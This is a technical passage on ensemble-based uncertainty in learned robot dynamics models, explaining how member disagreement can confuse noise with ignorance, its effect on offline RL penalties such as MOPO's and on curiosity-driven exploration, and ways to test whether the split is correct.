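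The variance bounds improve scores that divide by the noise. Suppose the disagreement at an unfamiliar state is 0.05 and the predicted variances are 100. The shortcut $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \text{disagreement}/\text{noise})$ gives 0.00025 nats, wrongly suggesting that the model knows the state well. Capping the variance at the upper bound of 0.01 raises the score to 0.90 nats. The lower bound keeps a variance near zero from turning a tiny disagreement into a large score.

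The variance bounds cannot create disagreement, because they do not change the members' means. In the excavator example, the members still predict a speed of about 1.0 at full command. With the same bounds, the total variance is at most 0.0105, a standard deviation of 0.10, and the real speed is almost four standard deviations from the prediction. An exploded variance output would at least have kept a cautious planner away from this command. The upper bound also prevents the members from predicting noise stronger than any in the training data, such as slipping on ice when all the data come from dry ground.

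### How well disagreement tracks model error

Measuring how closely disagreement follows the model's error requires a system whose true transition law is known. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, used a simulated pendulum with a two-dimensional state. They trained a probabilistic ensemble on transitions that a feedback controller produced along a spiral in the state space. They then compared a map of the difference between the true and learned next-state distributions with a map of the members' disagreement, both drawn across the state space.

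The model's error was low near the spiral and grew with distance from it. The disagreement score was also lowest along the spiral, and areas of low disagreement coincided with areas of low error. A suitable threshold on the score excluded the regions of high error while keeping a large part of the state space usable.

The comparison is visual, with no correlation coefficient or rate of missed errors. The maps cover only the actions the controller would choose, on a system simple enough to plot on two axes. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume sufficient model capacity, as they do in their later work. Their 2026 position paper reproduces the same maps, so it adds no second measurement.

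Their score depends on the members' variance outputs as well as their disagreement. For each pair of members, it fuses the two Gaussians by averaging their precisions, as Infoprop does, and then averages the KL divergences from each member to the fused Gaussian. When all variance outputs are equal, the score is a quarter of the ratio of disagreement (computed with $B-1$) to noise. A low score far from the data can therefore mean that the members agree, or that their variance outputs are large.

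In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran a probabilistic ensemble on the simulated half-cheetah as a comparison for models that learn from images. They showed the rollouts with the lowest and highest average uncertainty. In the uncertain one, predictions became unstable as errors accumulated. This fits the view that disagreement is a warning sign of errors in models that work on measured states. The evidence is limited, though, because they chose the rollouts by uncertainty, so one with large errors and little disagreement could not have appeared as the uncertain example. They describe the analysis as qualitative.

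Their main experiment used models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. They trained five predictors of the next internal state and measured their disagreement over 50-step rollouts on four simulated tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the distance between the predicted and actual body positions kept growing. The predicted states had drifted into regions that the training data covered well, where the predictors agree, although the simulated robot was elsewhere.

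This drift did not appear in the half-cheetah ensemble, but disagreement has the same limitation in any rollout. It indicates whether the current transition resembles the training data, not whether the rollout is still near the real trajectory. If one wrong step leads back to a familiar state, every later step can have low disagreement.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Larger networks can represent more complicated dynamics, which helps meet the capacity assumption, but the members of an ensemble of larger networks also tend to disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. As width grew, accuracy stayed about the same while mutual information fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers.

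Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble itself, because its layers average over many units. In an explicit ensemble of ensembles, if the means of single networks have variance $v$, the averages of independent groups of eight have variance $v/8$, although averaging adds no information about the dynamics. Kirsch does not consider this a proven explanation for wide networks.

In the digit ensembles, the wider networks disagreed less, but their mutual information separated digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing slightly better. This is possible because the ranking of inputs can be preserved when all the values shrink. On a harder image dataset, an earlier study that Kirsch cites found significantly worse detection. An alarm threshold set on a small ensemble would still be too high for a larger one and could miss real changes.

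Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the same trend in much larger networks. Disagreement between language models fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.08 to 0.20, so it was 17% to 37% lower with ten times as many parameters. The error that the members shared, which disagreement cannot show, fell faster, by an estimated 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the total error, though the exact shares depend on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

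These models choose the next word or character, so the numbers may not carry over to robot dynamics. The result still shows that disagreement can shrink without becoming a worse warning of error, because the error may shrink even faster. In some architectures, disagreement does fail as a warning. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that combine information from neighbouring points in a graph. The ensemble members converged to very similar functions and agreed even on shifted data, where their errors grew.

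### Ways to make members differ

The simplest way to preserve diversity is to train every member separately from the start. Training one network part of the way, copying it, and continuing each copy with a different order of data takes less compute. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the disagreement between members, and that the reduction grew predictably with the share of training they had in common. Separate training requires a full training run for each member, which is practical for the small networks of a robot model but not for a large language model.

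Kirsch tried to recover diversity from a single wide network after training. He trained ten masks, each selecting a different part of the network, and required every part to fit the training data. The resulting ensemble had mutual information close to that of ten separately trained networks. But the single wide network, using only the entropy of its own predictions, detected unfamiliar images better than the extracted ensemble did. Results on pre-trained image models were mixed.

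Randomised prior functions address the uncovered directions directly. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks, a trained one and a fixed one with random weights:

$$\mu_b(x) = g_b(x) + \beta\, p_b(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state and action, $g_b$ is the trained network, $p_b$ is the fixed one, and $\beta$ sets the influence of $p_b$. Training fits the sum to the data, so $g_b$ learns to cancel $p_b$ wherever there are transitions. Elsewhere training does not make $g_b$ cancel $p_b$, and the members differ because their fixed networks differ.

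In the vehicle example, weight decay now shrinks only the trained part of the tilt weight. If the fixed parts have a standard deviation of 0.5 after multiplication by $\beta$, the expected disagreement at a tilt of 2 is 1.0, equal to the squared error. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.04 again.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines randomized prior functions with bootstrap samples to help agents explore. It supports the method with simple experiments and an analysis of linear models, but leaves open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning. Young notes that such ensembles can become true posterior samples if the initial weights come from the right prior and training stays anchored to them.

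The fixed networks need no training, but each one adds computation to every prediction. If training stops before $g_b$ has fully cancelled $p_b$, the remainder also raises disagreement near the data. Choosing $\beta$ is harder, because the recorded transitions contain no information about directions they do not cover. For the tilt, an engineer can calculate from gravity how much a slope could change the vehicle's speed. For the excavator's valve, the engineer would need to know roughly where it stops opening, or test it at full command.

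## Noise counted as ignorance

In the excavator example, the members agreed too closely, so their disagreement understated the ensemble's ignorance. Members can also disagree in states that the training data cover well, because noise in the recorded transitions makes their fitted means differ. Part of this disagreement reflects real ignorance, because noisier data determine a mean less precisely. The rest comes from faults in the training or the calculation, and more data may never remove it.

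### Disagreement as noise divided by data

Suppose a robot has recorded $n$ transitions from nearly the same state and action, and the noise has variance $s^2$. The average of the $n$ next states has variance $s^2/n$ around the true mean. Each ensemble member fits the average of its own bootstrap sample, so the members' means also scatter with variance of about $s^2/n$. So even when ignorance and noise are separated correctly, the members' disagreement rises with the noise.

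Compare a noisy state-action pair that the robot has tried 100 times with a quiet pair that it has tried once:

| | Noisy pair | Quiet pair |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Transitions | 100 | 1 |
| Disagreement, $s^2/n$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| ½ ln(1 + disagreement/noise) | 0.005 | 0.35 |

The noisy pair has 100 times more data than the quiet one, yet its disagreement is 100 times higher. The disagreement correctly reflects uncertainty about the mean, which is about 0.1 for the noisy pair and 0.01 for the quiet one, but it misleads an engineer who reads it as a lack of data.

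The ratio-based score, which approximates the mutual information, ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. If $s^2/n$ replaces the disagreement, the noise cancels and the score becomes $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$, which depends only on the number of transitions. One more transition would halve the variance of the quiet pair's mean and cut the variance of the noisy pair's mean by 1%. The noisy pair's variance would still fall by more in absolute terms (0.000099 against 0.00005), so the better score depends on whether the engineer cares about relative or absolute accuracy.

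The value for the quiet pair is idealized. A bootstrap sample either contains the pair's single transition or omits it, and every member trained on that transition fits the same next state. In a real ensemble, disagreement on this pair would depend mostly on neighbouring data and the members' initial weights.

### When the ratio gives the wrong order

The ratio is reliable only if the noise estimate is accurate. If the quiet pair lies in a region that all members fit badly, the members might output a variance of 0.08 for it, as in the badly fitted part of the sine curve. The quiet pair's score then drops from 0.35 to 0.0006, below the noisy pair's score. If the members instead fit the noisy pair's transitions too closely and output a variance of 0.01 rather than 1, the noisy pair scores 0.35, the same as a pair that the robot has tried once.

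Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested the ratio on a task with five options, or arms, that each give a random reward with a mean of 2. The standard deviation rises from 0.1 for the quietest arm to 2.1 for the noisiest. The agent stored one reward per arm and chose which to learn from. When it chose by prediction error, it picked the noisiest arm too often. Choosing the least-used arms worked better, but didn't account for noisy arms taking longer to learn. Choosing by the ratio worked better still, and came close to a method that was given each arm's true error.

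Their ignorance term, however, adds the squared distance between the observed reward and the ensemble's mean to the disagreement, so that it also captures errors that all members share. A single observed reward contains noise, so the term averages $s^2$ even for an arm whose mean the agent knows exactly. Because the score divides this term by the noise, such an arm scores about 0.27 nats on average instead of zero, given Gaussian noise and a correct noise estimate. This excess is the same for quiet and noisy arms, so it doesn't favour the noisy ones.

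### Members that memorise the noise

The value $s^2/n$ assumes that each member averages over the noise. A network large enough to fit every training point exactly may not do so. In an extreme case, each member copies the next state from the nearest transition in its own bootstrap sample, so its mean contains the noise of that one transition. Because the samples overlap, two members copy the same transition about 46% of the time, and their means agree exactly. Otherwise they copy different transitions, and their means contain independent draws of noise.

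The disagreement is then about $0.54\,s^2$, and collecting more data does not reduce it. For the noisy pair it is 0.54 instead of 0.01. The variance outputs make the error worse because they shrink when the members fit their own training points exactly. If these variances fall to 0.01, the ratio-based score is 2.0 nats, above the 1.61-nat maximum for five members. The split would then count almost all of the pair's uncertainty as ignorance, although there is little left to learn about it.

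Real networks are smoother than this, so their disagreement should lie somewhere between the two values. Weight decay and early stopping bring it closer to $s^2/n$ but also make the means more biased. If members train on identical data without resampling, they can memorise the same noisy targets. Their predicted means then match at those points but are wrong by the noise of one transition.

### Members that predict different outcomes

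Suppose again that a ball may bounce left or right off an edge, and that the record contains one bounce each way. Among the bootstrap samples that contain at least one of these bounces, about 27% have only the left bounce, 27% only the right, and 46% both. A member whose sample has only the left bounce predicts left with a small variance, and a member whose sample has only the right bounce predicts right, also with a small variance. Most of the total variance then appears as disagreement between members, although the direction of the bounce is random with even odds.

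With two transitions this isn't unreasonable, because the direction might depend on some small difference between the two strikes. With five bounces each way, fewer than 1% of the samples contain no bounces to a given side. Nearly all members then predict a mean near the middle and a large variance, and the split counts the spread as noise.

With some training losses, the members can keep disagreeing however much data there is. Under absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error, the best prediction is the median. For a ball with two outcomes, the median is whichever bounce the member has seen more often. If the record splits evenly, about half of the bootstrap samples contain more left bounces and half contain more right ones, no matter how long the record is. With outcomes at −1 and +1, the disagreement stays near 1 while $s^2/n$ falls towards zero. If the ball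 goes left 60% of the time, all the members eventually predict only the left outcome.

### Few members and sampled states

The chance error in a five-member estimate matters more when a program searches for high disagreement. Among 100 independent pairs that are equally noisy and equally well known, the highest estimate is typically about 3.5 times the true value. Since the errors scale with $s^2/n$, the largest ones are mostly in noisy or rarely visited states.

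A larger error occurs if each member draws one next state from its Gaussian and the program takes the variance of these draws instead of the variance of the predicted means. The result is the total variance, which for the noisy pair is 1.01, about 100 times the disagreement. Averaging several draws per member reduces the error slowly. With 100 draws each, the estimate is still 0.02, twice the correct value. The members already output their means, so the program can use those directly.

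### MOPO and offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of transitions and cannot collect more. It therefore cannot discover by trial that its model is wrong somewhere, so many methods lower the predicted reward where the model seems unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

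where $r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ an estimate of the model's error, and $\lambda$ a weight. They proved that the agent's return in this penalised model is never higher than its real return, provided that $u$ is at least the distance between the learned and the real transition laws. Under this theory, the penalty can be zero wherever the model is correct, however noisy the system is.

The algorithm that they ran uses a different quantity:

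$$u(s,a) = \max_b \lVert \sigma_b(s,a) \rVert$$

This penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, taken over all components of the next state. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and reasoned that the ensemble would contribute the epistemic part and the learned variances the aleatoric part. They chose the maximum to be cautious and acknowledged that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee. The formula doesn't include differences between the members' means, so their disagreement doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty is about 0.01 on the quiet pair and about 1 on the noisy pair, where it would still be about 1 after a million transitions.

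MOPO still worked well. Yu and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded transitions from simulated robots, where 0 is the score for random behaviour and 100 is the score for an expert. MOPO beat the same kind of algorithm without a penalty on 11 of them. On the hopper's "mixed" data, for example, it scored 67.5 against 49.8. The exception was the hopper's "medium-expert" data, where it scored 23.7 against 56.0.

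This is probably because the robots in these tests are deterministic. Without noise, a member's variance output reflects only the squared error of its mean, so MOPO's penalty could measure model error. On a noisy robot, the penalty would also include the noise.

### The comparison of penalties

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with several alternatives on the same ensembles. One alternative, from the MOReL method, is the largest distance between two members' means. Another is the total variance, which Lu and colleagues call "ensemble variance".

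They measured how well each penalty ranks transitions by the model's true squared error. In the first test, they trained a model on one dataset and evaluated it on others from the same robot. In the second, they trained agents inside the model without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and recorded their trajectories in the model. They then put each state and action from these trajectories into the real simulator to find the correct next state. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty orders the transitions exactly as their errors do.

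| Penalty | Other datasets: half-cheetah | Other datasets: hopper | Rollouts: half-cheetah | Rollouts: hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance output (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

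In rank correlation, MOPO's noise term came close to the measure of disagreement, and the total variance did slightly better than both. The gap between the noise term and disagreement was wider in linear correlation, where they reached 0.41 and 0.57 respectively on the hopper's other datasets. The last two penalties depend heavily on the exact shape of each member's Gaussian, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such penalties are sensitive to how well the members estimate their distributions.

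Lu and colleagues tested how well the penalties detect the 10% of rollout steps with the largest errors. The area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.89 for the largest variance output and 0.90 for the other two leading penalties. The penalties were worse at detecting states far from the recorded data, with areas of 0.76 to 0.78. The model can correctly predict a state that is far from the data.

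Next, an automatic search chose the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of members for each dataset. The average score over the 12 datasets rose from 34.2 with MOPO's settings to 65.2. The search chose the total variance or its square root on nine datasets and MOPO's largest variance output on three. It never chose the distance between means.

The type of penalty explains only part of the gain. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the search kept MOPO's penalty but raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8 by using 12 members, a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The original settings allowed weights and lengths of only 1 or 5. The number of members also changes this penalty, because the largest of 12 variance outputs tends to exceed the largest of five, whereas the total variance hardly changes.

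Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based reinforcement learning had so far used only deterministic environments. Counting noise as ignorance doesn't hurt a penalty's performance in such tests, so the ranking doesn't show which penalty to use on a noisy system. On a noisy system, the total variance would count noise as ignorance, as MOPO's penalty does.

### What later offline methods use

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the ensemble members' means. In its two-armed example, the data contain only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The members disagreed about ten times more on the unseen arm than on this one. MOPO's penalty could rank the recorded arm as more uncertain, because a well-trained member predicts a standard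 deviation of 0.5 for it, while training doesn't constrain the member's prediction for the unseen arm.

A penalty on the right quantity can still be harmful. If it is large enough, the agent always picks the recorded arm, even when the unseen one gives more reward. Ni and colleagues therefore drop the penalty. They train the agent on all the ensemble members, treating each as a possible world, and it learns to try the unseen arm briefly before committing. It gets slightly less reward than the cautious agent when the unseen arm is worse, and clearly more when it is better. On the robot tasks, they use disagreement only to decide when to stop a simulated rollout, which let rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps. Their method was competitive with leading cautious methods over 33 datasets and set new best results on seven. However, a fixed threshold on disagreement would cut rollouts short in noisy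 states that the members model well, because $s^2/n$ is higher there.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the penalty. Its method draws a member at random for each simulated transition and gives more weight to members whose predictions fit the agent's current estimates of future reward. This fit is calculated from the expected value of the next state under each member, so noise in a single draw doesn't affect the weight. However, a member can fit the agent's estimates because both are wrong. Lin and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier ones on deterministic and stochastic benchmarks.

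The older penalty is still in use, often mislabeled as epistemic uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation as its uncertainty estimate and says this represents epistemic uncertainty effectively. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, separate from noise. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists MOPO among the methods with epistemic penalties, and warns that inaccurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty often reduce performance. An engineer who relied on these descriptions when training an agent for a noisy machine would get one that avoids noise, however much data was recorded.

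### Exploration drawn to noise

Unlike an offline agent, an exploring agent looks for states where its model could improve. Many curiosity-based methods reward it for prediction error. This works in a deterministic system, where errors shrink as the model learns, but in a noisy system some errors never shrink. The standard example is a television in a maze that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it can keep earning reward there forever. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that such methods often get stuck where the dynamics are random and have several distinct outcomes.

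Total variance has the same weakness. Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, studied PILCO, an algorithm that learns a probability distribution over possible dynamics and plans with the total uncertainty. Lines warns that PILCO could therefore target noisy regions where it has little to learn. On three simulated pendulum tasks, Lines split the uncertainty in PILCO's predicted cost into epistemic uncertainty and noise. When PILCO learned efficiently, the epistemic share was high. PILCO does not explore deliberately, so this association doesn't show that an agent would learn faster by seeking out states where that share is high.

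Pathak and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for disagreement between five deterministic networks, which they trained on bootstrap samples to minimise prediction error. They argued that, with enough data, every network should predict the mean of the random outcomes, so the variance between networks falls even though each prediction remains wrong.

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A good exploration reward should end up equal for both. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, while prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In a simulated maze with a sparse reward at the goal, disagreement and prediction error performed about equally as exploration rewards, but disagreement did better when there was a television on the wall.

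They also used Atari games with "sticky" actions, where half the time the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods there. On Pong it learned more slowly at first than prediction error with random features, but reached a higher score. Disagreement between copies of one network with randomly disabled neurons did worse than disagreement between separate networks.

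These results assume that the networks average over the noise. Networks that memorised individual outcomes would keep disagreeing about the television. Even without memorisation, disagreement favours noisy states before it fades. An agent that always tries whichever of the two pairs in the first table has the higher disagreement keeps $s^2/n$ about equal for both, so it tries the noisy pair 10,000 times for each time it tries the quiet one. With the ratio-based score, it would try both equally often. To minimise the total squared error of the two means for a given number of trials, the best allocation is in proportion to the standard deviations, or 100 to 1, so disagreement sends the agent to the noisy pair too often and the ratio doesn't send it there often enough.

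## How to check whether a split is right

Disagreement and the ratio-based score guide exploration well only if the ensemble's noise and ignorance terms are accurate, which can't be checked from its outputs alone. Engineers usually test calibration, meaning whether the predicted intervals have the right width. That width depends on the total variance, which can be right even when the split is wrong.

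### Two splits with the same predictions

The five-member example, with a noise term of 0.04 and a disagreement of 0.02, gives the next state a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.245. An ensemble whose members all predict a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.06 gives the same mean and standard deviation, so both 95% intervals run from about 0.52 to 1.48.

The residuals don't separate model error from noise either. If the real noise variance is 0.04 and the error of the ensemble's mean varies by state, with an average square of 0.02, the residuals have a variance of 0.06. They have the same variance if the noise variance is 0.06 and the mean is exactly right. When the errors of the mean are Gaussian, the residuals have the same distribution in both cases, so the cases can't be told apart from the residuals, however many transitions there are. When the errors take only the five values of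 the example, the two distributions differ by about 0.0004 nats per transition, and detecting this reliably would take roughly 12,000 transitions.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with X-ray scans. A model that gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast is calibrated if half of the bones with that prediction need one. This could be because every scan is ambiguous, or because half of the scans clearly call for a cast, the other half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish them. With only one diagnosis per scan, we can't tell which is the case.

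*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in general, you can't tell from data with one outcome per input how far a model is from the true distribution without assuming something about that distribution. For dynamics, modellers usually assume that similar states and actions lead to similar next states, so neighbouring transitions work as approximate repeats. This assumption failed on the rapidly oscillating curve of Jiménez and colleagues, where the training points were too far apart to trace the cycles.

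Recalibration doesn't help. The eight networks that reported almost no ignorance of the hidden property would pass every calibration test, as Young notes.

### Resetting a simulator

In a simulator, an engineer can repeatedly reset the system to the same state, apply the same action, and measure the spread of the results. With 1,000 resets, the sample variance estimates the noise variance with a standard error of about 4.5%. If the noise variance is 0.04, the average of the 1,000 outcomes estimates the true mean with a variance of 0.00004. The engineer can then compare the ensemble's predicted variance with the measured noise, and the disagreement among its members with the squared error of its mean prediction. Each state gives only one squared error, so the engineer has to average the second comparison over many states.

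The measured noise variance depends on what the reset restores. In the example of the robot on unseen ice, a reset that restores both the velocity and the surface gives a noise variance of 0.01. A reset that restores only the recorded velocity and draws a new surface each time gives 0.05. The right comparison for the variance output is 0.05, because the members' inputs don't include the surface. Many standard simulated robots are deterministic, so the correct noise term is zero everywhere, and a test on them cannot show whether an ensemble measures real noise correctly.

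Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tested the split on whole trajectories. They argue that all the randomness in observed trajectories comes from noise, so a forecast with the right noise should have the same distribution as the observations. They measured the distance between the two distributions at each time step on two simulated tasks with strong noise, one with a robot pushing objects and one with a drone, for models with little ignorance and models with a lot.

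They warn that the usual split can count ignorance twice, because model ignorance during training also inflates the noise estimate. Their own method fits the noise to the difference between each observed trajectory and a randomly chosen member's forecast, and it came closest to the observed distribution. However, this distance is measured on the complete forecast, so a model with the right overall spread but the wrong split could also score well.

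### Adding noise of known size

An engineer can also add noise with a known variance to the data and check whether the noise term rises by that amount. Suppose the engineer adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.02 to the recorded next states and retrains the ensemble. The average variance output should rise by 0.02, and the disagreement should rise by only about $0.02/n$, where $n$ is the number of transitions near the state. The noise must go only into the values that the members learn to predict, because noise in their inputs would also make the starting state uncertain.

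This test can be run on a physical robot because it changes only the recorded data. The controller can also add noise to the commands and record only the intended ones, but to calculate the expected rise, the engineer then has to know how strongly the robot responds to a command.

Members that memorise their training targets fail the test. In the extreme case where each member copies its nearest transition, the disagreement rises by about 0.011, however many transitions there are. But the test only measures how much the terms change, so it misses ignorance that was already in the noise term. When five members shared an error of 0.3, their variance outputs averaged 0.15, although the real noise was 0.04. The added noise would raise that average to 0.17, which is the correct increase, but the noise term would still contain 0.11 of error.

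### Growing the dataset

Another test is to train the same ensemble on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 transitions from one source. The noise term should stay the same, and the disagreement should fall to about a quarter of its previous value at each step. If the noise term falls too, it included model ignorance. If the disagreement levels off well above zero, the members may be memorising noise. The test needs only computing time and works on data already recorded from a physical robot.

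Young notes that researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows, and that at least one widely used method builds this decline into its formula. This check misses ignorance that more of the same data cannot reduce, such as the part of the variance output that comes from unseen ice.

But the correct value for ignorance does not have to fall. In Young's example with two conditions, observations from one condition carry no information about the other. If one observation in 10,000 comes from the informative condition, Young's lower bound implies that at least 0.09 of the original 0.368 nats of ignorance remain after 7,800 observations.

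The correct mutual information can even rise as data are added. In another of Young's examples, two candidate laws agree in the range of the data and differ only in amplitude beyond it. More points within the range don't help show which law is right, but they make each law's prediction beyond the range more precise. A single observation there would then distinguish the laws better, so the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with two data points to 0.0145 with 32. An engineer who expected it to fall would reject this correct estimate.

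Young turns this into a statistical test. If only a new source of data can reduce the ignorance, mutual information cannot fall as the dataset grows, so a significant fall refutes the claim that a new source is needed. The test was correct in all 20 trials, ten in which more data could help and ten in which it could not. It needs the exact mutual information, which Young could calculate because the candidate laws were known. On a robot, an engineer would have only the ensemble's estimate, which is the quantity in doubt. A flat curve is also inconclusive, because a slow decline looks flat over a limited range of dataset sizes.

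### Two outcomes from the same input

Two independent outcomes of the same state and action are enough to separate noise from error, on average. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the outcomes, $f$ the true mean, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\bar\mu$ the ensemble's mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 (y_1 - y_2)^2\right] = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(y_1 - \bar\mu)(y_2 - \bar\mu)\right] = (f - \bar\mu)^2$$

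The difference between the two outcomes doesn't depend on the mean, so it measures only the noise. Averaging the product of the two residuals cancels the independent noise and leaves only the model's error. Neither formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian or that the networks are large enough.

For the two cases at the start of the section, the product averages 0.02 when the noise is 0.04, and zero when the noise is 0.06. One pair is not enough to distinguish the cases, but the average over 100 pairs from different states has a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough. The pairs must be held out from training, because a member's residual is too small on an outcome it has fitted. Johnson and colleagues describe a related regression method by Lahlou and colleagues, which estimates noise by training a network to predict the squared difference between two outcomes.

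Their own method is for discrete outcomes. They train one network to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the network knows the true distribution, the first answer gives it no useful information about the second. If it doesn't, the first answer improves its prediction, and the size of the improvement measures its ignorance. The estimated epistemic variance for an outcome $y$ is

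$$\hat p(y)\,\big(\hat p(y \mid y) - \hat p(y)\big)$$

where $\hat p(y)$ is the predicted probability of $y$ and $\hat p(y \mid y)$ is its predicted probability after the network has seen that the other answer was $y$. For a fair coin both are 0.5, and the ignorance is zero. For a coin that has either two heads or two tails, one toss determines the next, so the second probability is 1 and the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

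One test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The true distribution for a photograph is the share of people who chose each label. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table compares each method's estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error of its predicted probabilities.

| Method | Standard task: estimated | Standard task: actual | Harder task: estimated | Harder task: actual |
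|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network with an approximate Gaussian process on top | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, while the disagreement among its members stayed the same. It was trained on the same two labels per image as the other networks, but with each label as a separate example.

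Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to more than two outcomes. Their networks predict a mixture of distributions, as an ensemble does. They group all inputs that receive the same mixture and call the model higher-order calibrated if the predicted mixture matches the mix of true distributions in each group. The model's noise estimate then equals the average true noise in the group, for any data distribution.

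Exact higher-order calibration would require knowing the true distributions, but it can be approximated using $k$ independent outcomes per input. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and two outcomes suffice for a variance-like measure of uncertainty. In the X-ray example, a second independent diagnosis shows the difference, because two doctors often disagree about ambiguous scans but never about clear ones.

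The guarantee holds only on average over a group of inputs, so the noise estimate can be too high for some of them and too low for others. It also applies only to discrete outcomes, and the correction procedure needs a number of examples that grows as the number of possible outcomes to the power $k$. With $k = 2$, one state component sorted into ten intervals gives 100 possible pairs of outcomes, and 11 such components give $10^{22}$. For dynamics, the squared difference and the product of residuals are more practical because they work directly on continuous values.

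### Repeating a transition on a physical robot

An engineer cannot return a physical robot to exactly the same state, and some events, such as a collision or a broken part, happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur once per patient. They argue that no method can avoid this limit, because a model that cannot distinguish two inputs needs repeated outcomes to show whether they differ.

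Approximate repeats are possible on a robot that can return to a starting pose. If the starting states of a pair differ enough to move the expected next state by 0.05, half the squared difference between the two outcomes rises by 0.00125 on average. That is 3% of a noise variance of 0.04 but more than 12 times a noise variance of 0.0001, so the test works better on noisy machines than on quiet ones. Subtracting the ensemble's prediction from each outcome before comparing them removes most of the excess, provided that the ensemble is right about how the next state changes with the starting state.

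Conditions that the sensors don't record may also persist between repeats. If the robot on unseen ice makes both runs on the same surface, the pair test gives a noise variance of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.04. If the surfaces are drawn independently, it gives 0.05 and zero. Both results are correct for the conditions the engineer held fixed. Runs in quick succession therefore show what a better sensor could remove, and runs on different days show what the current sensors leave unpredictable.

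Johnson and colleagues used paired outcomes in a related way in a simulated lake crossing. The demonstrators always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the network's input showed it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the network's confidence was low for paths that might cross it, and filtering the paths by this confidence selected the safe route around the lake.

### Benchmarks of separated estimates

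Photographs allow a large-scale comparison, since several people can label the same picture and their disagreement shows how ambiguous it is. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. For 12 of the methods, including deep ensembles, they could split the entropy of the prediction into noise and ignorance. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the 12 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10. Pictures with a high noise estimate therefore usually had a high ignorance estimate too.

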